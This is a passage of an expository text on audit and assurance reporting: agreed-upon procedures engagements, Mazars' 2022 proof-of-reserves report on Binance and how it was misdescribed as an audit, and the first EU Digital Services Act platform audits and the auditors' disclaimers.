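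SSAE 19 also lets the accountant help design the procedures and develop them while the work is under way. The client only has to approve them before the accountant issues the report. By then, the client may know what the early checks found. The accountant must report the findings of each procedure performed, so the client cannot keep a bad result out of the report, but it could refuse to agree to the next check.

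The AICPA's ethics staff considered whether accountants who design the procedures are still independent. They saw no actual threat to independence, because the client also has to judge whether the procedures are appropriate. This is reasonable if the worry is that accountants will approve their own work, but it does not help an outside reader who is worried about the client.

Under AT 201, the parties can also limit the procedures as much as they want, although the accountant must do more than read a document. If the grant check took place under this standard, the foundation would have to accept responsibility for the decision to check only the 40 largest invoices. Another donor could become a specified party after the work was complete, but only if the accountant agreed and the donor accepted the same responsibility.

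### The same grant under limited assurance

The foundation could instead have asked for limited assurance on the charity's statement. The accountant would then have chosen the work, and might have compared each month's spending with the budget, asked why catering costs doubled in June, and looked at some invoices of various sizes. If the accountant had noticed that employee 4's salary did not match the timesheets, they would have had to consider whether the whole statement might be materially wrong and, if so, do more work.

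Suppose the accountant set materiality at €15,000 and found the same €9,720 of errors and nothing worse. The accountant could conclude that nothing had come to light to suggest that the statement was materially wrong. The foundation would receive one reassuring sentence, and might never hear about the laptops, the catering bill or the timesheets. (The room-hire payment could still be material if it turned out to be fraudulent.)

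The agreed-upon procedures report is therefore more useful to a funder that wants to recover every ineligible euro, even though it gives no assurance. Limited assurance is better for a reader who wants an accountant's view of the whole statement and has no time to interpret the details. With a table of procedures and findings, that reader would still have to work out what the findings meant for the rest of the grant.

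### The client can avoid awkward checks

A charity could use these rules to hide misspending. If a manager has been charging household shopping to the grant through small invoices, a director who knows this could propose a check of the 40 largest invoices against the bank statements. If all 40 matched, the charity could truthfully tell donors that an accountant had checked 80% of its purchases by value and found no exceptions, while the shopping stayed hidden.

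The usual reply is that the report shows exactly what the client picked. The accountant has to describe how the invoices were selected, so the foundation can see that 120 invoices went unchecked and ask about them. Audit reports usually contain much less detail about individual tests.

The reply is convincing for the foundation, which wrote the grant agreement, probably knows how grant money tends to be misspent, and can refuse to fund the charity again. It is less convincing for a member of the public who finds the report on the charity's website. The report describes the checks the accountant performed, but the reader has to know what a thorough examination would have included to notice a missing one. American accountants decided in 1949 that explaining the significance of omitted audit work was their responsibility, not the reader's. An agreed-upon procedures engagement returns that responsibility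 to the reader, which is fair to someone who agreed to the procedures but much less fair to someone who had no say in them.

The accountant's duty to refuse misleading procedures provides some protection, as does the rule against switching from an audit to a lesser engagement partway through without a good reason. But the duty to refuse depends on what the accountant knows. The director will not mention the shopping, and the accountant, who is paid by the charity, has little incentive to ask why the small invoices are missing from the list.

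A better solution is for the foundation to write the procedures into the grant agreement. The charity can still hire and pay the accountant, but it no longer chooses the checks. The foundation could require the accountant to take a random sample of 30 of the 120 smaller invoices and compare the goods on each with a list of eligible costs. If six of the 120 invoices were for household shopping, the sample would include at least one of them about 83% of the time. Another comparison with bank statements would not help, because the charity did pay for the shopping.

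## Binance, 2022: an agreed-upon procedures report received as an audit

In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars published an agreed-upon procedures report on the bitcoin that customers kept at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Mazars used ISRS 4400, the standard in the grant example, and stated that it gave no assurance. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, called the result "audited" the same day, as did several news outlets. Nine days later Mazars stopped issuing such reports.

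### Why exchanges wanted proof of reserves

Customers leave coins with a cryptocurrency exchange much as they leave money with a bank. In November 2022, FTX customers rushed to withdraw from the exchange, a Binance rival that had once been worth $32 billion. FTX went bankrupt, and at least $8 billion of customers' money was missing, according to NPR (2022). Customers of other exchanges then wanted to know whether their own coins were still there.

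Fortune (2022) reported that Zhao proposed "proof of reserves", meaning evidence that an exchange holds the coins it owes. The exchange's holdings are easy to check, because anyone can look up the balance of an address on a blockchain, the public ledger of who holds what. Its debts to customers are harder to check, because they are recorded in its private database.

Exchanges tried to let customers check that half by using a Merkle tree. A computer turns each customer's balance into a short code, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left. Changing any balance would change the final code, so customers can check that their own balance was included without seeing anyone else's. But if the exchange leaves out an account, only a check by that account's owner would reveal it.

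Binance (2022) published its own figures for bitcoin on 25 November and said it was looking for an "independent third party auditor" to validate the data. A full audit would have taken longer, and few large firms wanted the work. TIME's *Binance Auditor Mazars Halts All Crypto Work* quotes Zhao as saying that the four biggest firms "don't even know how to audit crypto exchanges". It also notes that Deloitte audited Coinbase, a listed American exchange, so auditing an exchange was possible. FTX had also engaged auditors, so an audit did not guarantee that an exchange was sound.

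### What Mazars checked

Mazars' South African practice issued *Binance POR Report 7 December 2022* (2022). The report covered customers' bitcoin, including two "wrapped" tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains, as of 23:59:59 UTC on 22 November. Binance had already published a ratio of 101% for that date, according to The Deep Dive. Binance and Mazars agreed on ten procedures, which Binance acknowledged as appropriate.

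For the assets, Mazars took Binance's list of addresses, looked up the balances on the blockchains and compared them with Binance's records. It found no difference above the agreed threshold of 1%. It also had to check that Binance controlled the addresses. One method was to tell Binance to move a set amount at a set time, which requires the secret key. For some frequently used addresses, though, Mazars only checked that two public websites labelled them as Binance's. Mazars disclosed in a footnote that these labels are not based on who holds the keys.

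For Binance's debts to customers, Mazars inspected the script that extracted customers' balances and relied on management's explanation of the script's settings. Mazars watched Binance run the script, checked the number of rows and the total, looked for duplicate accounts and built a Merkle tree.

### How 97% became 101%

Mazars reported two ratios, which come from these figures:

| | Bitcoin |
| --- | --- |
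| Held by Binance | 582,486 |
| Owed to customers | 597,602 |
| Lent by Binance to other customers | 21,860 |
| Owed to customers, minus the loans | 575,742 |

Dividing Binance's holdings by everything it owed gives 97%. Dividing them by the lower figure gives 101%.

Suppose Alice puts one bitcoin into a Binance savings product, and Binance lends it to Bob, who pledges other tokens as security. Binance still owes Alice a bitcoin but no longer has it. The 97% ratio counts the debt to Alice, while the 101% ratio leaves it out on the grounds that Bob owes Binance a bitcoin. Leaving it out is fine as long as Bob repays, or Binance can sell his tokens for enough to buy another bitcoin.

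Lending out deposits against security is ordinary business, and Binance explained the gap publicly. But according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*, Jesse Powell, co-founder of the competing exchange Kraken, objected that this was proof of collateral rather than reserves, and that FTX had used the same trick to look solvent. Powell had a commercial interest in the argument, and the report doesn't show whether Binance's collateral was good or as bad as FTX's. Forkast noticed that Mazars had not explained what the other assets were. In the tenth procedure, Mazars obtained a list from management to check that the pledged assets were worth more than the loans, but the findings column gives no amounts and doesn't state the result.

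So a customer who wanted to know whether all the bitcoin was there should have looked at the 97% ratio, which meant Binance was about 15,100 bitcoin short, or roughly $245 million. Even the 101% ratio showed a surplus of only about 6,700 bitcoin, and differences just under the 1% threshold could have added up to about 5,800 bitcoin without appearing in the report.

### What the report left out

The ten procedures did not cover

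- customers' holdings of anything except bitcoin;
- Binance's other debts, for example to lenders, suppliers or tax authorities;
- whether Binance had borrowed the bitcoin, or someone else had a claim on it;
- internal controls, such as who could move customers' coins;
- what happened to the coins after 22 November; or
- whether the Binance group as a whole was solvent.

A company is solvent if its assets exceed all its liabilities. An exchange that holds 101 bitcoin and owes its customers 100 is still insolvent if it also owes a bank more than the remaining bitcoin and its other assets are worth. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) adds that exchanges could lend each other coins just long enough to pass a one-time check.

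Mazars compared Binance's bitcoin with what the exchange owed its customers in bitcoin, which made its report more useful than the bare lists of addresses that several exchanges had published. Some criticism was therefore overstated. TIME's article, for example, described proof-of-reserves reports as showing only assets and not liabilities.

### "Audited proof of reserves"

Zhao announced the report on Twitter with the words "Audited proof of reserves. Transparency," as quoted in The Cryptonomist's *It’s official* (2022). Binance was more careful on its corporate account, writing only that it was working with "digital assets experts" at an audit, tax and advisory firm, according to CryptoSlate's *Third party auditor confirms Binance Bitcoin reserve is over collateralized* (2022).

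CryptoSlate's headline presented a set of findings as a confirmation. The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) said that Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. A post in the news feed on Binance's website explained agreed-upon procedures as "an audit that is limited in scale", which is the misunderstanding that ISRS 4400 is meant to prevent. The post and Blockworks both gave 575,742 as the number of bitcoin Binance controlled, but that number is what Binance owed customers after subtracting the loans.

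Other journalists read more closely. Kitco's *Binance users' Bitcoin accounts are 101% collateralized with BTC* (2022) quoted the no-assurance statement in full, despite its flattering headline. The Deep Dive looked up the standard and told its readers that such work is not an audit, and Forkast led with the 97% figure. These few articles can't show what most readers believed, but they show that the warning was clear enough to reporters who opened the document and easy to miss for those who worked from the announcement.

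Mazars made the misunderstanding more likely. Its report departs from ISRS 4400, or from the IAASB's guidance on wording, in several places:

| ISRS 4400 | Mazars's report |
| --- | --- |
| The title must clearly identify an agreed-upon procedures report. | The title is "Proof of Reserve ('POR') Report". |
| The report must warn that it may not suit other purposes. | There is no such warning. |
| "We have ensured" may imply assurance. | Mazars "ensured" that the script was designed to produce a complete and accurate list. |
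| "Conclusion" is a word associated with assurance. | The ninth procedure is to "conclude" whether the assets cover the debts. |
| The report must give the findings from each procedure. | The tenth procedure has no stated result. |

The first sentence of the report also gives its purpose as offering customers "additional transparency and reassurance". A few paragraphs later, Mazars writes that this is not an assurance engagement. An accountant sees no contradiction, because "assurance" is a technical term, but a customer might reasonably take reassurance from an accounting firm to mean the same thing. A week earlier, another exchange, BingX (2022), had used nearly the same phrase to advertise a report "verified by Mazars, a trusted third-party auditor".

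Mazars made a broader claim on its website than in its report. According to The Block, the firm wrote there that Binance's assets were more than 100% of "total platform liabilities", although it had looked only at bitcoin.

### Mazars stops

The report did not calm customers for long. The following week, after the arrest of FTX's founder and a news report about a government investigation of Binance, they withdrew $6 billion in three days. Binance paid the withdrawals, but it halted those of one stablecoin (a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) for eight hours.

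On 16 December, Mazars suspended its proof-of-reserves work for all crypto companies. In an email reported by TIME, the firm cited signs that the reports had not reassured markets, as well as intense media scrutiny. A spokesperson later cited concerns about how the public understood the reports. The official statement, quoted by NPR, stressed that the reports were not "an assurance or an audit opinion".

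The two reasons do not fit together very well. The reports' failure to reassure markets was a reason to stop issuing them if the firm, like its clients, had been selling reassurance, but hardly a reason if the reports were never meant to give assurance.

Mazars also deleted the web page with the Binance report, according to Reuters. This removed the no-assurance statement along with the findings, while Zhao's tweet and the headlines still circulated. Binance approached other firms, including the Big Four, but they refused. It then relied on a system in which customers verified their own balances, Blockworks later reported.

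### The regulators' warnings

In the United States, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden complained to the PCAOB about proof-of-reserves work, calling it a "sham audit". The board's investor advocate then published an *Investor Advisory* (2023) on 8 March, warning that these engagements are not audits and give the public no "meaningful assurance". According to the advisory, a crypto company's management can also decide whether to publish the result, so an exchange could commission a report and withhold it if the findings were bad.

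The PCAOB could do little more than issue a warning, because its standards and inspections do not cover this work, even when a PCAOB-registered firm does it. Some providers are not accountants.

An industry opinion piece in Fortune (2023) accused the senators of harassing auditors and argued that a sensible regulator would not scare them away from "a fit-for-purpose form of assurance". The piece had a point about the result, since Binance's customers had fewer outside checks after Mazars left. But calling the work assurance repeats the original mistake, at least for reports like the one on Binance, which gave no assurance.

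The SEC bulletin *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution* advises investors to see a "red flag" if a company presents such a report as equal or superior to an audit. By that test, Zhao's tweet was a warning sign about Binance, regardless of what the figures showed.

### What an accountant should do when a client misdescribes the work

ISRS 4400 has detailed rules on what the accountant writes but no specific requirement about what the client says afterwards, though the accountant's general ethical duties still apply. The standard allows the accountant to restrict the report's use, but that would have defeated the purpose here, because Binance wanted the report for its customers and prospective customers.

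The SEC's chief accountant, Paul Munter, addressed this gap on 27 July 2023 in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*. He advised that, before the work starts, the accountant can set limits in the contract on how the client may describe it, including on the use of words like "audit".

If the client misleads the public anyway, Munter recommends that the accountant consider a "noisy withdrawal", which means dropping the client and saying so, publicly if necessary. If that is not enough, the accountant should consider informing the SEC.

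Munter argues that investors may take the accountant's silence as agreement. The accountant knows exactly what the work covered, can easily correct the record, and holds a position of public trust. An accountant can write "this was not an audit" about a published report without breaching the duty of confidentiality. A firm that contradicts its clients in public may find it harder to win new ones, but the profession should be willing to lose clients who want to call such a report an audit.

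Munter also warned that if a client's false description is part of a securities fraud, an accountant who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial help may be liable too. His statement has no legal force, though, and it describes the noisy withdrawal as best practice, not a duty.

Mazars had done about half of this seven months earlier. It withdrew publicly and explained that its reports were not audits, but it blamed the way the public understood them. It did not mention in its statement that the chief executive of its best-known client had called one of them "audited".

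### Rules for stablecoins

Since those warnings, Congress has passed the GENIUS Act, which requires companies that issue payment stablecoins to have an accountant examine their report on reserves every month. Ho explains in *Accounting organizations urge banking agencies to specify AICPA standards* that issuers with more than $50 billion outstanding also need an annual audit, unless they already report to the SEC as public companies. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It does not require exchanges such as Binance to have their customers' bitcoin examined.

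The AICPA and its affiliate, the Center for Audit Quality, have asked regulators to specify that the monthly examination must follow AICPA standards and give reasonable assurance. Both bodies represent accountants, who would do the extra work. Still, a fixed level of assurance would prevent the issuer from picking a few easy checks.

The examination would not remove every gap in the Mazars report. The Center for Audit Quality noted that the proposed rules seem to limit the examination to what is in the monthly report, and may leave out other requirements for reserves. It suggested that accountants could examine a randomly chosen day, which would make it harder to borrow assets just for the examination, and could examine internal controls once a year. The AICPA has published criteria for such controls. PwC's *Building trust in stablecoins with the new AICPA controls criteria* recommends them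 as a complement to reserve reports, because reserve reports cover only a point in time.

### Can readers tell the difference?

Researchers have rarely tested how outsiders read agreed-upon procedures reports. Most relevant experiments compare audits with reviews, or reasonable assurance with limited assurance.

In *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025), 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students standing in for ordinary investors read about a fictional electronics company's water use. Each participant saw an accountant's report that gave either reasonable or limited assurance, then rated on 11-point scales how likely the information was to be fairly stated, accurate and complete.

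The students had less confidence in information with limited assurance than in information with reasonable assurance, but they still trusted the former more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, this gap between students and auditors disappeared. So the students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but underestimated the difference.

The experiment probably understates the problem outside the laboratory. Participants had to answer questions about the type of report, and anyone who got them wrong received feedback and tried again, whereas Zhao's followers had no such check on their understanding. The auditors' answers are only a benchmark, since auditors may also misjudge the value of their work.

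*Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) comes closer to the Binance case because it included a compilation, in which an accountant arranges the client's figures into financial statements and gives no assurance. Participants saw less risk in an investment with a compilation than with no accountant involved, less again with a review, and least with an audit. They had the order right. But the first step suggests that an accountant's name reassures people even when the accountant promises nothing. (There may be a good reason for this, since an accountant might refuse to work with an obvious fraud.)

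Miller, in *An Experimental Research Study on the Effects of the Type of Accounting*, found that bank loan officers did not understand a review report the way standard-setters intended. Loan officers read accounts for a living, so there is little reason to expect crypto customers to do better with an agreed-upon procedures report, which is rarer.

### What the no-assurance wording achieved

John Reed Stark, a former SEC enforcement official, cited the missing opinion to argue that the report was itself a red flag. The report's format helped critics even more than its disclaimer did. Mazars had to list its procedures and findings, so any reader could find the 97% figure, the loans and the addresses it had checked only by their labels.

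No wording in the report could have prevented misunderstanding among people who never opened it. Fortune (2023) was still calling it an "audit" in February, two months after Mazars had publicly denied that it was one. The magazine also said the result meant that Binance's assets exceeded its debt, which would have been a finding of solvency.

Another weakness of the standard is that it judges procedures against their stated purpose. Mazars defined the purpose as showing that certain bitcoin existed, was under Binance's control and was "collateralized", as the report defined that term. The procedures mostly suited that purpose. But customers wanted to know whether they would get their money back, and the procedures were plainly inadequate for that. A client can therefore meet the requirement by narrowing the stated purpose, while advertising the report to people who have a broader one in mind.

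Under the IAASB's guidance, accountants should consider whether an assurance engagement would serve the report's users better, and in December 2022 one clearly would have. Binance had promised a full audit in due course, but in February 2023 it announced a delay and blamed the limitations of the accounting industry.

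## Audits under the EU Digital Services Act: disclaimers applied to platforms and algorithms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other harms online, requires the largest online platforms to have an independent auditor examine their compliance at least once a year and to publish the report. Binance could decide whether to hire an accountant and which checks to pay for, but these platforms have no such choice. The auditor must aim for reasonable assurance, so agreed-upon procedures alone do not meet the requirement.

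Platforms published the first two rounds of audit reports in late 2024 and late 2025. Accounting firms performed most of the audits, and they adopted the disclaimer of opinion from financial auditing. They disclaimed an opinion on some of the Act's most important provisions, mainly because the European Commission was already investigating the platforms under those provisions.

### What the auditor has to do

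The audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Designated services include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search and Wikipedia. The Commission enforces the Act against these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Each company selects its own auditor, after checking that the firm is independent and competent.

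The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It defines reasonable assurance in nearly the same way as accountants do. Before the audit starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then provide access to data, staff, premises, computer systems and test environments without undue delay, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

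A platform that withholds evidence therefore breaks the law, which gives the auditor a stronger position than the accounting standards alone could. The auditor can also report the refusal as a breach, because Article 37 is one of the provisions to audit. But the first round of audits covered Article 37 for only four of 19 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025).

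For each obligation, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "positive" if the platform complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion using the same three labels. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a service that meets 69 of 70 obligations receives the same overall opinion as one that fails 40.

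An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain the circumstances and the reasons. The regulation has no name for this outcome, so the auditors had to come up with one.

### The 14 provisions EY left out at Facebook

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first-round audit of Facebook. Holznagel lists them in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. They include the rules on handling users' reports of illegal content, on deceptive design, on protecting minors and on giving researchers access to data. They also include most of Articles 34 and 35, which require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. KPMG left out six provisions in its audit of TikTok, including the same parts of Articles 34 and 35.

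EY explained that the Commission's investigation might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence" about Facebook's compliance, and that it could not form an opinion without that evidence. It added that Meta, Facebook's owner, "did not impose any limitations on our procedures" and had cooperated fully with EY's requests about the investigation.

Accountants would call this a scope limitation caused by circumstances beyond the client's control. The auditors of most other Adani companies had made a similar argument about SEBI's investigation.

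The European Contact Group, an industry coalition of accounting firms that includes EY and KPMG, published a paper on the subject. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the paper advises that in many cases auditors should not give a conclusion on a platform's compliance with an obligation while the Commission is investigating it. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also want to avoid the legal or professional trouble they could face if their conclusion later conflicts with the Commission's.

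### Does an investigation prevent an audit?

Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a provision under investigation, and considered three excuses the auditors might have offered. If the work involved sensitive information, the platform could redact the published report, but the auditor would still have to do the work. A lack of cooperation might justify skipping a provision, but EY had said that Meta cooperated. A company's right not to incriminate itself is narrow, and the auditors had not invoked it.

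The delegated regulation does allow for missing conclusions, since it requires auditors to explain them. But the auditor must actually be unable to reach a conclusion. Under financial auditing rules, being unable to see one piece of evidence is not a scope limitation if other procedures would provide enough. For example, an auditor who wants to know how Facebook handles reports of illegal content could submit a few hundred reports and record what happens. Holznagel notes that something similar took place under an earlier German law.

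Reasonable assurance is not absolute, so it already allows for the possibility that the Commission's file contains worse examples than the auditor found. A court, a journalist or a former employee might hold such evidence about any company at any time.

The auditors have a better case where the law is vague. Nobody has settled what counts as an adequate assessment of systemic risk, and the Commission's decisions will help to define it, so an auditor who gives a view beforehand may turn out to have used the wrong test. But unclear criteria affect every platform, including those the Commission is not investigating. The same firms reached conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 for most of those platforms, as EY did for YouTube.

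The possibility of unseen evidence is also a weak reason to withhold negative conclusions, though it supports caution about positive ones. A platform could be hiding violations that would prove a finding of compliance wrong, but unseen evidence is unlikely to overturn a clear violation that the auditor has already found.

The delegated regulation generally requires more testing when an auditor has reasonable doubts about the information a platform has provided. The auditor must adapt its methods to get the evidence it needs and test the obligations concerned. Outside indications of risk can be enough to raise such doubts. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as one such indication, although the regulation does not mention investigations explicitly. On that reading, EY should have done the most work on the 14 provisions for which it gave no conclusion.

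### FTI's audit of X

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for the first round of audits. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how it managed systemic risks. FTI still assessed those obligations and reached negative conclusions on two of them, Articles 34(2) and 35(1).

According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what users see), content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks on its service. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people, only as a safeguard. FTI thought X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risks.

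FTI withheld one conclusion in this area, on Article 34(3), which requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. FTI could not verify that X had kept these documents or even produced them. X also told FTI that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, but did not provide it. This scope limitation is much more ordinary than EY's because the client should have had the missing evidence.

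KPMG raised a fair doubt about FTI's work. Of the 19 first-round audits, 17 followed the accountants' standard ISAE 3000. The audits of X and Wikipedia did not, and KPMG could not tell what standard supported their claim to reasonable assurance. KPMG competes with FTI for these audits and was defending an approach it had used itself, but readers still cannot easily check that FTI meant the same thing by "reasonable assurance" as the other auditors did. FTI's report is good evidence that an auditor could examine these obligations during an investigation, but weaker evidence that its conclusions were right.

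X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, the law's uncertain meaning and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

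Albert thinks X chose its new auditor because it could expect the firm to withhold judgement. The timing fits, but X may have had other reasons, and some EU rules on financial audits require companies to change auditors periodically. India requires listed companies to publish a departing auditor's reasons for leaving, but the DSA has no such rule, so outsiders can only guess why X changed auditors.

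### "Negative" (Qualified)

BDO followed the industry group's advice. In the report that X published for 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. These provisions covered deceptive design, systemic risks, the public archive of advertisements, researchers' access to data and parts of the process for handling reports of illegal content. BDO wrote that it had not received enough documentation on the reasons for the Commission's proceedings or the criteria behind them, and called this a circumstance beyond X's control.

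BDO reached no negative conclusion on any other provision. It called its overall opinion "'Negative' (Qualified)" because of the ten gaps, and stated that the opinion would otherwise have been "Positive with comments".

ISA 705 separates what an auditor found to be wrong from what the auditor could not find out. BDO used ISAE 3000, which makes the same separation, but its report contains language from several different outcomes:

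| Wording in BDO's report | What an accountant would normally mean by it |
| --- | --- |
| "Negative" | The nearest equivalent is an adverse opinion, which says that the subject fails |
| "Qualified" | The opinion holds, except for a stated matter |
| BDO could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to conclude on X's compliance | A disclaimer of opinion |
| BDO's evidence was sufficient and appropriate for its opinion | The auditor had enough evidence to give an opinion |

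Under ISA 705's categories, an accountant would have given a qualified opinion if the ten gaps were not pervasive, stating that X complied except for the possible effects of what the auditor could not assess. If the gaps were pervasive, the accountant would have disclaimed an opinion. Neither outcome implies that X failed to comply, and BDO's evidence did not show that it had.

The delegated regulation contributed to the confusion. It compresses the four cells of ISA 705's table in this way:

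| The auditor's position | ISA 705 | Delegated regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found a material but limited problem | Qualified opinion | Negative |
| Found a material and pervasive problem | Adverse opinion | Negative |
| Lacks evidence on a material but limited matter | Qualified opinion for "possible effects" | An explanation, with no label |
| Lacks evidence on a material and pervasive matter | Disclaimer of opinion | An explanation, with no label |

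Under a literal reading of the regulation, X would have received a better overall opinion than the one BDO gave. The overall opinion is "positive with comments" if the auditor has reached at least one conclusion of that kind and no negative ones, even if it has not reached a conclusion on everything. X met this test, although BDO had not examined ten of the most contested provisions. BDO avoided that result, which would have been far more misleading than the opinion it chose. But it could have stated that it was unable to give an overall opinion and explained why, as the regulation also allows.

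KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that the volume of Commission investigations led EY to give no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram, while it led to a negative opinion for X. A reader comparing the grades might conclude that X had done worse than Facebook, but the difference came from the auditors' choice of label.

BDO's remark that the result would otherwise have been "Positive with comments" also deserves some suspicion, because it is close to the partial clean opinion that ISA 705 forbids alongside a disclaimer on the financial statements as a whole. The ten provisions included both on which FTI had reached negative conclusions a year earlier, and X had declined to make the changes that FTI recommended. The delegated regulation requires auditors to take previous audits into account when assessing the risk of error, so BDO had some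 evidence about these obligations even without the Commission's file.

BDO's work has another gap, unrelated to the investigations. For 14 obligations, X reported that nothing relevant had occurred in the period, so BDO examined only how X had designed its processes and did not test whether they worked. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A service of X's size would be unlikely to have no such users in ten months, and a sceptical auditor might have tested X's statement first.

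On 5 December 2025, about a week after the second round of reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations. One violation concerned X's advertising archive, which lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO's report had reached no conclusion on the archive.

### Meta's claim of over 90% compliance

When the first reports appeared, Meta announced that "over 90%" of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance. Meta reported that EY had reached conclusions on 54 provisions, with five findings in which EY thought Meta had not fully met the requirement. It also reported that EY had reached no conclusion on 14 provisions because of the Commission's investigation.

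If the five findings concern five different provisions, Meta fully complied with 49 of the 54 assessed provisions, or 90.7%, which matches the announcement. If the 14 unassessed provisions are included, EY confirmed full compliance with 49 of 68, or 72.1%.

The counts are fairly reliable. Holznagel's list for Facebook also has 14 provisions. Meta described the five findings as spread "across Facebook and Instagram", so two might concern the same provision. That would raise the lower figure only to 73.5%.

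Meta's true rate of compliance could be higher than 72%, because it may have complied with some or all of the 14 provisions. If it complied with all of them, the rate would be 63 of 68, or 92.6%. The audit is consistent with any rate between about 72% and 93%, and Meta published a figure near the top of that range.

Meta's wording was narrowly accurate because it referred to a share of "conclusions", and Meta disclosed the 14 gaps further down the same page. But it went too far when it ended by saying the results show it has measures in place for "all areas in scope of the audit", because EY had not confirmed this for the 14 provisions.

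Meta also stressed that it had received no "adverse" conclusions. EY had used the accountants' phrase "except for" for the five shortcomings, and Meta presented this as a milder category than non-compliance. The delegated regulation has no such category, and a provider that has not complied with an obligation should get a negative conclusion. KPMG's study of the first round counted the "except for" conclusions as negative, since it found that every service except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion. The accountants' vocabulary therefore helped Meta, whereas it made X's result look worse than the evidence did.

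### Benchmarks written by the platform

Even when an auditor reached a conclusion on a provision, the test may not have been demanding. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found that EY mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's definition where one existed.

For instance, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which Facebook blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. EY did not discuss whether that was strict enough. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY explained that any of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

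An audit can hide a failure completely if the auditor does not define what compliance requires. Under Article 38, platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY, the auditor, had never defined what a genuine choice would require, and it raised no objection.

Auditors can point to the delegated regulation, which says that they should define the criteria "on the basis of" information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can only mean using the platform's measurements, because otherwise the auditor is checking compliance with the platform's opinion of the law. But the regulation's preamble says that if a platform complies according to its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with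 comments". This steers auditors towards a positive grade even when they think a benchmark is too lenient.

FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor can do more. The Act requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language, so FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the benchmark it used. Such tests are crude, but disclosing the benchmark lets readers challenge the results.

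### No assurance on algorithms

The auditors made a separate exclusion for algorithms, whether or not the Commission was investigating the service. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), EY wrote that it had examined YouTube's algorithms only as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. It gave no opinion, conclusion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because, it said, algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce the biases of the people who programmed them. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's on TikTok and in Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

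One innocent explanation for the clause is that an auditor that concludes YouTube complied with the Act does not want readers to think it has certified every recommendation as accurate or fair. Financial auditors similarly warn that an audit gives no assurance about a company's future.

Several obligations are about the algorithms. A platform has to assess how the design of its recommender systems affects systemic risks, and then reduce those risks. EY reached conclusions on these obligations for YouTube. If EY had no assurance about how the recommender system was designed or how it operated, it is hard to see how it could be confident that YouTube had assessed the system's risks properly.

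The procedures EY described were mostly checks of paperwork. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and determined that the main parameters matched the public description. This tests whether the description is accurate, but it would not reveal, for example, whether the system tends to lead teenagers from fitness videos to content about eating disorders.

The delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse compliance "including as regards algorithmic systems", and to test those systems where they have reasonable doubts or think tests are necessary. The preamble suggests simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which the tester deliberately tries to make a system fail. The preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, and an auditor without reasonable doubts may lawfully do less. But Holznagel thinks no auditor could have lacked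 such doubts, because researchers, journalists and former employees had published so much about the harms of recommender systems.

EY also put the clause under the wrong heading, "inherent limitations", which is for things that no audit could establish. The clause is really a limit on the scope of the work, because someone with access to a recommender system can run experiments to see how it behaves, and the law gives the auditor that access. As an inherent limitation, the clause had no effect on EY's conclusions. If EY had treated it as a scope limitation, it would have needed to ask whether the missing evidence undermined its conclusions on the risk provisions, and perhaps qualify them.

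American auditors of retirement plans now handle exclusions better, because they describe the exclusion at the start of the report and give no opinion on the value of the certified investments.

### KPMG's totals for both rounds

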